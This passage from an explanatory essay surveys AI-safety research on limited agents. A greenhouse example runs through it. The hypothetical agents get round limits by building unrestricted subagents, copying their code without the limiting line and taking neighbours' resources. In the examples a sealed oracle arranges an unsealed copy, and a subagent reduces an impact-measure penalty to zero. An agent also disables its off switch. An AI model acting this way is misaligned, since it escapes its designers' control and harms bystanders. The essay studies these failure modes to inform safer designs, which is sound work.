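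Demski's counterpoint explains why a trained system may start out with limits. It gives less reason to expect the system to keep them once it can rewrite itself, because it then chooses changes based on its own forecasts. Ordinary training could have produced the half-weight greenhouse agent, and that agent would still rewrite its Wednesday self if it could.

### Preferences with gaps

Designers could also limit an agent by giving it incomplete preferences, which leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose the greenhouse agent prefers one plan to another only if the first is better for the yield or for the neighbours and worse for neither. It then prefers using the helper that keeps to the greenhouse over working alone. Using the helper that may act anywhere gives a higher yield but does more harm, so the agent has no preference between that plan and either of the others.

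If one of two options is slightly improved, an indifferent agent will choose it, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Here, raising the unlimited helper's yield from 0.95 to 0.99 does not give it one. Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences tends to close them. They model the agent as a committee of "subagents", each with a utility function and a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and get three offers to swap it for one with a randomly chosen topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. The percentages below assume that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

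| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance of ending with it, both using vetoes | Chance of ending with it under a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract to give up these vetoes before the offers begin. If they both gave up their vetoes for certain, the chance of anchovy would fall to 15.2%. To keep it at 16.8%, they make a random draw when they sign, and David gives up his veto with a probability of 7/9. The contract then only moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises the expected utility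 of each by 0.048.

With probability 7/9, the committee now ranks all five toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Otherwise, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, and a utility function can represent that as a tie. Either way, the committee now behaves like a single utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. No utility function fits such preferences, because C would need the same utility as both A and B. The agent can commit to accepting C in place of A with one probability, which makes C more frequent, and B in place of C with another, which makes C less frequent. Both effects vary continuously with these probabilities, so some pair of probabilities leaves the frequency of C unchanged and replaces some A outcomes with B. On this argument, any agent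 that is not a utility maximiser has an incentive to change its preferences.

The greenhouse agent's preferences have this structure, in which A is working alone, B is the helper that keeps to the greenhouse, and C is the helper that may act anywhere. If the agent closed its preference gaps as John and David did, it would start to accept the unlimited helper in place of working alone. But if it begins by working alone, it never builds the unlimited helper, and the only way to keep that frequency at zero is never to accept that helper, so the contract offers no improvement. John and David can benefit because they sometimes end up with anchovy anyway. The greenhouse agent would be in their position if it began with, say, a leaking pump that did even more harm than the unlimited helper and gave a poor yield, because it would then accept whichever of the three plans came first.

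Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weaknesses in their own argument. John and David ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. That makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance, but it is odd for an agent that rewrites itself. The members might also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no contract that suits both.

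In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the loss on the veto rule rather than the gaps. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the agent knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will not stay with mushroom, and it can do this without changing its preferences. If it doesn't know about the second swap, it may stay with mushroom, but it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

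Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley answered that such an agent can compare lotteries. If the agent would swap anchovy for pepperoni and has a 50% chance of being able to do so later, accepting anchovy gives it an even chance of ending up with either topping. If it prefers this lottery to mushroom, it accepts. If it has no preference, it can reasonably accept the anchovy or keep the mushroom. One reader objected that keeping the mushroom would still be a mistake, since the lottery turns out better than mushroom in one case and is unranked against it in the other. Thornley replied that a rule against such choices would lead to circular preferences.

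Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gave formal proofs for this side of the argument. Under his rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses and picks any that no other plan among them previously beat. He proves that such an agent never foreseeably leaves itself worse off by its own ranking, even under uncertainty. He also considers "trammelling", the worry that after enough choices the agent will behave as though its preferences were complete. If the agent discovers further choices that lead to no new options, its choices between unranked options remain arbitrary. New options can close some gaps in its preferences, but under certain assumptions some gaps always remain.

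Wentworth objected that this puts all the trammelling at the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. In his essay, Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it did not prefer the hay. Petersen added in the comments that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Wentworth cared more about what the agent does after choosing, particularly whether it would stop people from changing the plan. Petersen answered that further requirements in Thornley's proposal deal with this, but he had not yet analysed an agent that meets them all.

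The replies show that an agent can avoid losses without closing the gaps in its preferences, but not that it would keep those gaps. Thornley conceded that filling a gap will not lead an agent to choose anything it now ranks lower, so the usual argument for goal preservation gives it no reason to keep the gap. He called this a serious limitation and was considering two remedies. One relies on an argument by Timothy L. Williamson that filling a gap can lead to bad choices among other options, though a short version of the argument did not convince Thornley. The other is to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake, so that protection of the gaps would depend on what the agent values.

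### What would an unstable agent settle on?

Armstrong planned to study what unstable goals turn into when an agent can modify itself. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that the answer might help designers preserve the parts of an unstable goal that they need, such as low impact, and perhaps express them as a utility function. The greenhouse agent with a badly defined penalty could become an agent that maximises the yield alone, or one that maximises the yield minus a fixed measure of harm. Both are expected utility maximisers, but only the second gives any weight to the neighbours. A satisficer could turn into almost any kind of agent, because so many redesigns meet its threshold.

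The pressure to settle on a utility function depends on how many decisions the agent makes. An agent that makes trillions of related decisions could lose a great deal through a series of inconsistent trades, which can't happen to an agent that makes only one decision. An agent could avoid such losses and keep its unusual preferences if it had enough memory to check each decision against its earlier ones, or enough foresight to choose its whole policy at the beginning. Real agents have limited memory and foresight, so they may replace their record of past decisions with a simpler utility function that roughly fits it.

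Even an expected utility maximiser is stable only under certain conditions. It must face neither the outside pressure nor the memory shortage behind Omohundro's exceptions, and it must be able to trust its own future reasoning. It must also have no reason to change itself for acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another. If it is unsure whether a rewrite will preserve its goal, it may still accept the risk for a large enough expected gain.

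If designers can work out which utility function a self-modifying agent would settle on, and that function still protects the neighbours, they can give the agent that function from the start.

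## Why might a scope-limited agent build a subagent without the limit?

An agent that never changes its own code can still get around its limit by building another agent without that limit. Armstrong calls this the subagent problem in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Suppose designers tell an AI to achieve a goal X using only a certain number of computer cycles. The AI can comply by creating a subagent that pursues X with no restriction on cycles, as long as creating the subagent fits within the AI's allowance.

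For example, the greenhouse agent might have 1,000 hours of computing for the season. If it plans the watering itself, it uses all 1,000 hours and gets a yield of 0.80. It could instead spend 50 hours writing a program that plans the watering on rented machines, which run for 100,000 hours and raise the yield to 0.95. The agent has kept to its allowance and has 950 hours left. The limit would prevent this if the program took 1,200 hours to write, but an agent that is itself a program may not have to write much, because it can copy its own code and leave out the line that sets the allowance.

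Armstrong finds the same gap in limits on energy and in satisficing. He also describes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which its designers keep in a sealed computer. The oracle can stay there while arranging for someone outside to build an unsealed copy.

Subagents also make an off switch less useful. Designers can install one and give the AI a reason to let them use it, but switching off the original AI achieves little once its subagents are doing the work. Armstrong points out that even an AI with a reason to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents.

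He thinks it is almost always a good idea for an AI to create subagents with the same motivation, whatever that motivation is. This is probably too strong, because building a subagent takes resources and making it reliable is hard. But the agent needs only one case in which a subagent is worth building.

### Two limits that permit the same helper

The agent's choice in the greenhouse depends on which plans its limit excludes and how it scores the rest. The table below adds a fourth plan, in which the agent opens the neighbours' valves itself, for a yield of 0.88.

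| Plan | Yield | If only the agent's goal has a limit | If a rule also covers the agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.80 | permitted | permitted |
| Opens the neighbours' valves itself | 0.88 | permitted | forbidden |
| Builds a helper that works only on the greenhouse | 0.90 | permitted | permitted |
| Builds a helper that may act anywhere | 0.95 | permitted, and chosen | permitted, and chosen |

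If the agent values only the greenhouse's yield, it builds the helper that may act anywhere, because 0.95 is more than 0.90.

Adding a rule that limits the agent's own actions doesn't change the result. The agent writes the helper's program on the greenhouse computer and assembles its parts on the greenhouse bench, so every step follows the rule. The helper then opens the neighbours' valves. The rule stops the agent from taking the water directly, for a yield of 0.88, but still lets it take the water through a helper, for a yield of 0.95.

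Now suppose the season is so wet that extra water is worthless and both helpers score 0.90. The agent is indifferent between them, so it will probably build whichever is easier to specify. The unlimited helper only needs a request for a high yield, while the limited one also needs a description of where the greenhouse ends, which pipes belong to it, and what to do about a pump that draws on a shared main. If the longer description uses computing time worth 0.001 of the yield, the limited helper scores 0.899 and the agent builds the unlimited one. The greenhouse's neighbours could still be harmed, because a helper that may act anywhere might use their land or electricity for a trivial gain.

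The limited helper could also be easier to build. If the designers wrote the limit into the agent's program, copying the whole program copies the limit, and removing it would take extra work. But a limit can also sit outside the program, like the oracle's sealed computer or a filter that blocks certain commands on their way to the pumps. A copy running on other machines would not have that filter. A rule that the designers wrote for one named controller might also not apply to a copy.

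Ties of this kind are much more common for a satisficer, which accepts any plan that reaches its threshold. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that a satisficer's helper could be dangerous without being a maximiser. A satisficer that needs paperclips might build a machine that can't plan but makes paperclips and copies of itself.

### A universe divided into regions

The neighbours' water shows that an agent with a small goal can still use outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical model of when an agent will take them. The model divides the universe into n regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its current state. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.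 The agent divides these among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions are available there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter and technologies that make further actions possible.

The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for the final state of each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always follows a feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every possible state of the region. This definition formalizes a limit on what an agent values, because an agent with a domain goal is indifferent to every region outside its domain.

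Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start but always gives them back, and that includes at least one action that produces new resources. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves free.

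By the paper's first theorem, if an agent is indifferent to region i and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. The agent may take the region's resources because doing so doesn't lower its utility.

The second theorem concerns what the agent must do. Let u be the highest utility that the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose there is a plan for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region i that meet three conditions:

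1. The cheap lunch is compatible with the plan.
2. The resources from the cheap lunch cover what the plan needs at every step.
3. The plan's utility is greater than u.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy then includes a non-null action there.

In the greenhouse example, the neighbours' field is region i and the water is the resource. The agent uses a pump in the field and gets back both the pump and the water. The best yield without that water, u, is 0.90, and the yield with it is 0.95. All three conditions hold, so every optimal strategy takes something from the field.

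A third theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about region i. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of that region. The result still holds if the plan's utility is greater than u + Δ. If Δ is 0.03 for the neighbours' region, the agent still takes the water, because 0.95 is greater than 0.93. If Δ is 0.30, the theorem no longer applies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells, each containing 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and gives one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

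Suppose the greenhouse starts as 0000 and the field as 1111, and the agent gives the field a weight of zero. If the agent uses only the greenhouse, it has to burn one cell for every cell it changes, so the greenhouse ends with two 1s and two Xs. If it burns the field instead, it can turn all four greenhouse cells into 1s, leaving the field as XXXX.

Giving the field a positive weight doesn't stop the agent from changing it. In every optimal strategy, at most one cell of the field ends as a 0, because the agent either changes the others to 1s or burns them. If the neighbours wanted their field to read 0110, no weight would produce that result.

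The model contains no subagents, since the agent can act in every region itself. If a rule keeps the agent's own actions inside the greenhouse, it can no longer reach the field directly, but the water there is still worth 0.05 to it and a subagent can fetch it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention delegation only in passing, as "a surefire way to satisfice".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that gets most of its energy from the asteroid belt will also take what it can from the Earth, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They were answering Tipler and others, who had argued that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful elsewhere.

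That loss could be large if people can defend what they have. Suppose the neighbours have a probability p of catching the unlimited helper, and would respond by damaging the greenhouse enough to cut the yield to 0.50. The expected yield with the unlimited helper is then 0.95 − 0.45p, which is below the limited helper's 0.90 if p is above about 11%. One reader of Armstrong's essay on satisficers similarly suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest requests to a takeover that could provoke opposition and end in its defeat. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade and cooperate while it gains more that way than by force, but they expect this to stop once the agent is much more powerful than everyone else.

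The model is simple. Its agent knows exactly what its actions will do, finds the best possible strategy, and stands outside the universe it acts on. The model also treats regions as independent, but real regions aren't, because water seeps and smoke drifts between them. The theorems therefore show which strategies would benefit a system of limited ability, but they don't predict whether it would find them. A more capable system is more likely to do so.

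### Can an agent ever be sure that it has finished?

The second theorem requires that outside resources improve the result, which they wouldn't if the agent could fully achieve its small goal without them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent with a small goal may never regard it as fully achieved. An AI that cared only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet, could use resources from elsewhere to compute better ways of running that volume and to build stronger defences around it. The benefit of extra resources would diminish steeply, but so would the effort of getting them, because the AI could expand with almost no further effort once it had launched a single self-copying probe.

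Bostrom extends the point to a goal of making just 32 paperclips. An agent that maximises expected utility could make them, count them, check them against the specification, then check again in case it had made a mistake. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before but still adds some, so the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources for more checks, unless some other action has a higher expected utility.

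Suppose the greenhouse agent's utility is 1 if it has 100 kilograms of tomatoes in store and 0 otherwise. After the first count, there is a 1% chance that the store is short and the agent hasn't noticed. Each recount cuts the remaining risk by 90%, and the agent can make up any shortfall it finds.

| Recount | Risk of an unnoticed shortfall afterwards | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.009 |
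| Second | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| Third | 0.001% | 0.00009 |
| Fourth | 0.0001% | 0.000009 |

If recounts have no downside, the agent never stops. If each one lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.0005, perhaps because it uses electricity that would otherwise keep the tomatoes cool, the agent stops after the second. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the agent having no better use for its resources, which is more likely when its goal covers one small thing and gives no weight to anything else.

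One reply is to limit the goal in time as well as in size. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would fetch the milk first, because hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would delay the delivery. But once it had delivered the milk, it could still turn the Earth into computers to confirm that it had. A goal of delivering the milk within ten minutes avoids this, because no check made after the ten minutes can change whether the AI succeeded.

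A repeating goal has a similar effect. Suppose the greenhouse agent must have 100 kilograms in store at the end of every season. After three recounts, the risk of a mistake is 1 in 100,000, so further checking can reduce the risk by at most that much. If seizing the district's computers for more recounts carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fight that ruins next year's crop, the agent does better to stop counting and start planting.

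These replies remove most of the reason for endless checking, provided that the deadline is definite. But the agent still has some reason to acquire more machines, because they would allow more checks before the deadline. Its own deadline also gives it no reason to make a helper stop when the season ends, just as it gave it no reason to prefer a successor that shuts down.

### What counts as a subagent?

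Designers might try to close all these gaps by forbidding the agent from creating subagents, or by extending its limit to any it creates. Either rule needs a definition of a subagent, which Armstrong thinks is almost impossible to give. He lists several awkward cases. The AI might work through a company, an employee or a person it has seduced. It might scatter a thousand pieces of code across different computers that only occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population could make everyone serve the AI's purpose.

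The greenhouse agent could get the neighbours' water in most of these ways. It could hire a contractor to move the pipe, or persuade a neighbour that the tomatoes need the water more than the beans do. A rule broad enough to forbid all of these might also stop the agent from ordering seeds, because the seed merchant's staff would be acting at its request.

The best definition Armstrong had found by September 2015 was that subagents are intelligences that can plan and that react to events. Their presence should therefore reduce the effects of some events. For example, a meteor heading for the Earth would normally have a huge effect on the future, but a much smaller one if capable agents were there to divert it. He saw two weaknesses in this test. An AI could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. The test could also give the wrong answer if, for example,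 the meteor carried an alien agent that would reorganise the solar system only if it found no subagent on Earth.

In an earlier post, *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), Armstrong proposed identifying an agent by its importance instead, as whatever part of the world is most valuable to know about or to change. His example is an observer that wants to gather resources and can see everything in the world at one moment, but can send only a short message about it to a copy of itself that will act. The message would almost certainly mention any powerful agent, because it would be a rival. If importance suddenly shifts from one part of the world to another, the agent may have created a subagent. The method can also detect whether the original still controls the subagent, because if it does, changing the original's goal would still make a large difference.

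An AI could try to cheat by making its behaviour depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, so that everything seemed equally important. Armstrong counters this by comparing that world with one without the AI, where the atoms' positions would matter far less. If the AI instead spread its work over many subagents, an investigator could look for importance that was concentrated at first and then dispersed.

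A reader objected that this defines powerful things rather than agents. Armstrong had already accepted that the definition does not identify agents exactly, but he argued that anything it wrongly picked out would also have to be important. The definition is therefore more useful for preventing a takeover of the planet than for preventing the theft of some water. The greenhouse agent's helper could take all the neighbours' water and still be relatively unimportant in the district.

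*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) later defined agents without reference to their power, roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers would be one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

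This definition is precise enough to test, but it leaves a gap that the greenhouse agent could use. The agent could work out when the neighbours are asleep and write a fixed program that opens their valve at two o'clock every night. The program would never adapt, so it would not count as an agent by itself, only as part of a larger system that includes the agent that wrote it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices of this kind are unavoidable. It starts from four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. To judge whether a system meets any of these conditions, an observer must make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. For instance, the boundary around a person using a stick, an example from Niels Bohr, may include the stick or leave it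 out, depending on what the person is doing.

As with the stick, whether the rule covers the helper depends on where the designers draw the agent's boundary. If the boundary excludes the helper, its actions don't count as the agent's and the rule doesn't cover them. If the boundary includes the helper, the agent breaks the rule as soon as the helper touches the neighbours' valve. Designers can choose the wider boundary, but they would have to draw it before they knew what the agent would build.

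Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency depend on the observer's perspective. They also distrust judgements based on behaviour alone, since very different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity.

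Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents, but they do not claim that all of them are. Their condition could therefore help an inspector rule out agency but not establish it. It would also be a poor basis for a ban on subagents. A heater that learns a household's habits might be in Class III and harm nobody, while the program that opens the valve every night is well below Class III. The neighbours lose the same water whether a planning machine, a timer or a persuaded farmer takes it, which is a reason to penalise effects outside the domain rather than try to recognise agents.

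### Existence, creation, influence and independence

In January 2016, Armstrong returned to the problem and listed four things that designers might control even without a full definition.

| What designers control | Armstrong's suggested method | What it would mean in the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Require the AI to have little impact, or an undetectable one | A helper that disturbed the district would be ruled out |
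| Creation | Restrict the AI's outputs to a fixed set | The agent could only send settings to its own pumps and lamps |
| Influence | Detect what is important for the future and keep subagents from being so | A helper could exist but not affect much |
| Independence | Keep subagents aligned with the original and shut them down with it | Switching off the agent would also switch off its helpers |

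Restricting outputs relies the least of the four on recognising a subagent. An agent that can only choose a temperature between 15 and 30 degrees will find it hard to build anything. But the agent is less useful, and the restriction weakens if people act on its outputs. For example, an agent that writes advice for the gardener can ask the gardener to install a program.

In 2015, Armstrong favoured the low-impact approach. He thought it would keep an AI's subagents from having much influence, though it would not stop the AI from creating them or make it destroy them. He thought the most promising version was one that gives the AI a reason to make itself undetectable in the future, because it would then have to erase its subagents along with its other traces. He worried that any subagents still running could exploit any loopholes in the definition of influence, and he later worked through toy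 worlds in which a subagent does get past an impact measure.

He considered influence and independence particularly tricky. A formal definition of importance has to match what people mean by it, and nobody had defined a goal of "dying" precisely enough that every subagent would die with the original AI. One idea was to require that the AI's influence end if the AI stopped. Although meant to rule out subagents, this requirement would have given the AI a reason to build powerful ones, because it could comply by having them reverse their earlier influence if anyone destroyed the AI.

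### The robot and the hundred doors

Armstrong also tried to define subagents by the information they process. He imagines an agent called Clippy that wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to be put to sleep, and a few seconds later somebody will announce which door is correct. Clippy has a simple robot with a sound recorder and can program the robot in advance to open a door.

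The robot has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip if it picks a door at random, and a 100% chance if it listens to the announcement and understands it. An observer could therefore measure how much the robot is doing for itself by how often it succeeds. A robot that could work out only whether the number was odd or even would have 50 doors left and a 2% chance. Each further yes-or-no fact would roughly double that chance.

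Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without knowing where they are, while one with a cannon has to locate them first. A robot with neither has to bargain with, trick or seduce the guard, which takes far more processing. Armstrong hoped to grade the robot's abilities more finely by adding more guards, other agents and other ways to get the paperclip. The scale would run from a robot that carries out some prepared action, such as going to a random door, to one that Clippy has moved into and controls completely.

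The guard example also shows why success alone is an unreliable measure of intelligence. The robot with the bomb gets past the guard as surely as the one that can talk its way through, so an observer has to know what equipment a robot had before judging how intelligent it is. In the greenhouse example, a helper that watches the neighbours and chooses its moment would rank high on the scale, and a timer that opens their valve every night would rank near the bottom, but both would take the same amount of water if the neighbours always slept through the night. Armstrong presented the test as a preliminary idea and thought it would probably fail unless something was added to it.

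## How did subagents defeat impact measures?

Some impact measures penalize changes in what the agent itself could do, not changes in the world. In 2020, Armstrong used a small grid of squares to show how a subagent can reduce a penalty of this kind to zero. A penalty on outside effects seems to avoid the problem of defining subagents, because the agent may build anything as long as the world changes little.

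### Attainable utility preservation

Armstrong's main target was attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact measure that penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. If a badly written goal leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, correcting the goal doesn't repair the equipment. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal. Its designers don't yet know what that goal is, so they have the robot preserve its ability to pursue a range of other goals.

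The designers supply these auxiliary goals. In situation s, the penalty for action a is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a first and then worked only for that goal. The agent's score for the action is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the main goal, λ is the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

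Suppose the greenhouse agent has two auxiliary goals, filling a reservoir and running a cold store. If it does nothing this hour, it could still score 6 on the first and 4 on the second. If it installs a large pump, it could score 8 and 3. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3. With a scale of 10 and λ = 1, installing the pump lowers the agent's reward by 0.3.

The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. Hiding in the factory would leave the agent better able to pursue every auxiliary goal than if it were off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

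The AUP tests used five small gridworlds, each with a side effect to avoid, such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to the side effects, but in one test five of them were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect. The version that learned without a model of its world failed one test by disabling its own off switch. The choice of baseline caused this failure, and it also matters for subagents.

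### One step of inaction, or a whole episode

The baseline in the formula above is the world in which the agent does nothing for one step. It could instead be the world in which the agent does nothing for the whole episode, but Turner and colleagues preferred one step because the longer comparison can create strange incentives. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to disposal. If the robot had never acted, the vase would be gone, so it incurs a penalty for as long as the vase survives. It can collect its reward and then throw the vase away to end the penalty.

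In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call this the offsetting problem and point out that some offsetting is welcome. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. But reversing an old change could do serious harm if people have since made decisions that rely on it.

The one-step baseline can underestimate delayed effects. In the off-switch test, the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step has a value of γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1 before scaling, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or is shut down.

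The usual remedy is a rollout, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it acted once and then waited for several steps, and compares that with waiting throughout. But a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, so this comparison makes ordinary steering look like a large impact.

### The blue button and the red button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an agent that moves one square at a time and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The only auxiliary goal is for a robot to step on a red button, which is worth 1 the first time it happens. The agent does not receive this auxiliary reward, which is used only to penalize it for changes in its ability to get the red button pressed.

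If the agent is d turns from the red button, that ability is γ^d. It starts 8 turns away, so with γ = 0.9 this is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. From three parts to its west, it can build a subagent with the same abilities as its own. It attaches the legs only after installing this program: "On your first two turns, do nothing. After that, do what you please." The last phrase stands for any behaviour the agent chooses.

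Under the one-step baseline, the agent compares each action with waiting for that turn.

| What the agent does | Its ability afterwards | Its ability if it waits instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps one square towards the red button | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.048 |
| Joins the parts, leaving off the legs | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Installs the program | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Attaches the legs and switches the subagent on | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
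| Waits while the subagent acts | any value v | the same v | 0 |

Building the subagent doesn't change how quickly the agent can get the red button pressed, because the agent doesn't move while it builds and its quickest option is still to walk there. Switching the subagent on doesn't change this either, because the subagent stands still for two turns and can't help or hinder. After that the agent only waits, which is exactly what the baseline assumes, so its penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

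If the red button is far away, staying still for two turns might not be enough, because the subagent could get in the agent's way later. In Armstrong's more general program, the subagent watches the agent. If the agent heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the agent's ability at the old value. Once it is clear that the agent is doing something else, the subagent is free. The agent never heads for the red button, so the subagent never has to help or hinder it.

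One reader thought this was circular, because the agent's best route depends on what the subagent will do, and the subagent's behaviour depends on whether the agent is taking its best route. Armstrong answered that a simple rule is enough. If the subagent will get out of the way as soon as the agent starts moving, walking to the red button is clearly the best way to press it, and an agent that does anything else isn't trying to press it.

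Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix* gives an example in which the subagent becomes very powerful. A long corridor leads to the blue button, and squares in alcoves along it permanently give any robot the power to teleport. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. To keep the agent from gaining this power, the designers give the red button a large value, say 100.

At the start, the agent is two moves from a teleporter and needs one more to reach the button, so its ability is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. Moving one step nearer would raise this to 81, a change of 8.1, while the blue button is worth at most 1. Without a subagent, the agent therefore zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. If it has materials for a subagent, it stays where it is and builds one, and the subagent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This is worth doing if the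 agent's own walk would take three turns longer than building the subagent.

Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a penalty of zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by allowing other scoring functions in place of the Q-values and adjusting λ during use. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Against Armstrong's subagent, the choice of scoring function would matter more than the adjustment, because a better λ helps only when the penalty reflects the harm.

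### Do rollouts catch the subagent?

Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on a related impact measure, objected that the one-step baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. She argued that the version with rollouts is the fair test, in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's 2020 posts. In that version, the agent has to predict what happens after it switches the subagent on and then waits, so the subagent's later actions count toward the measured impact.

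Armstrong found that the result depends on how the agent behaves in the imagined rollout. If the rollout uses a fixed pattern of behaviour other than waiting, such as pacing to and fro, the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's ability to reach the red button while the agent paces, and to act freely otherwise. Nothing important changes in the rollout because the agent paces throughout, but in reality the agent stands still, which frees the subagent at once.

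If the imagined behaviour is waiting, this trick fails because the subagent can't tell the imagined future from the real one. The measure then works like the whole-episode baseline, starting when the agent creates the subagent.

Krakovna also suggested choosing an auxiliary goal that a subagent would be bound to affect, such as reaching any state except the one before its creation. Armstrong doubted that designers could do this without first defining a subagent. She replied that they only need to recognise the starting state. His stronger objection was that a penalty for the subagent doesn't prevent its creation unless it is larger than the penalty for other useful plans, and an intelligent subagent could control the auxiliary goals very finely. Designers who want any work from the agent must set λ low enough to permit some impact, and building the subagent might incur a smaller penalty than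 any other useful plan.

Krakovna agreed that the agent might benefit from building the subagent, but for a different reason. Rollouts repeatedly penalize a driver on a winding road for turning the wheel, while the whole-episode baseline doesn't. An agent that built a subagent to switch from rollouts to the whole-episode baseline would avoid those repeated penalties.

### Power gained and power lost

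With the whole-episode baseline, the agent can no longer reset the comparison by waiting. Nothing moves in Armstrong's grid if the agent does nothing, so the baseline ability stays at 0.430. Armstrong then considers penalties for gaining power, for losing it, and for both.

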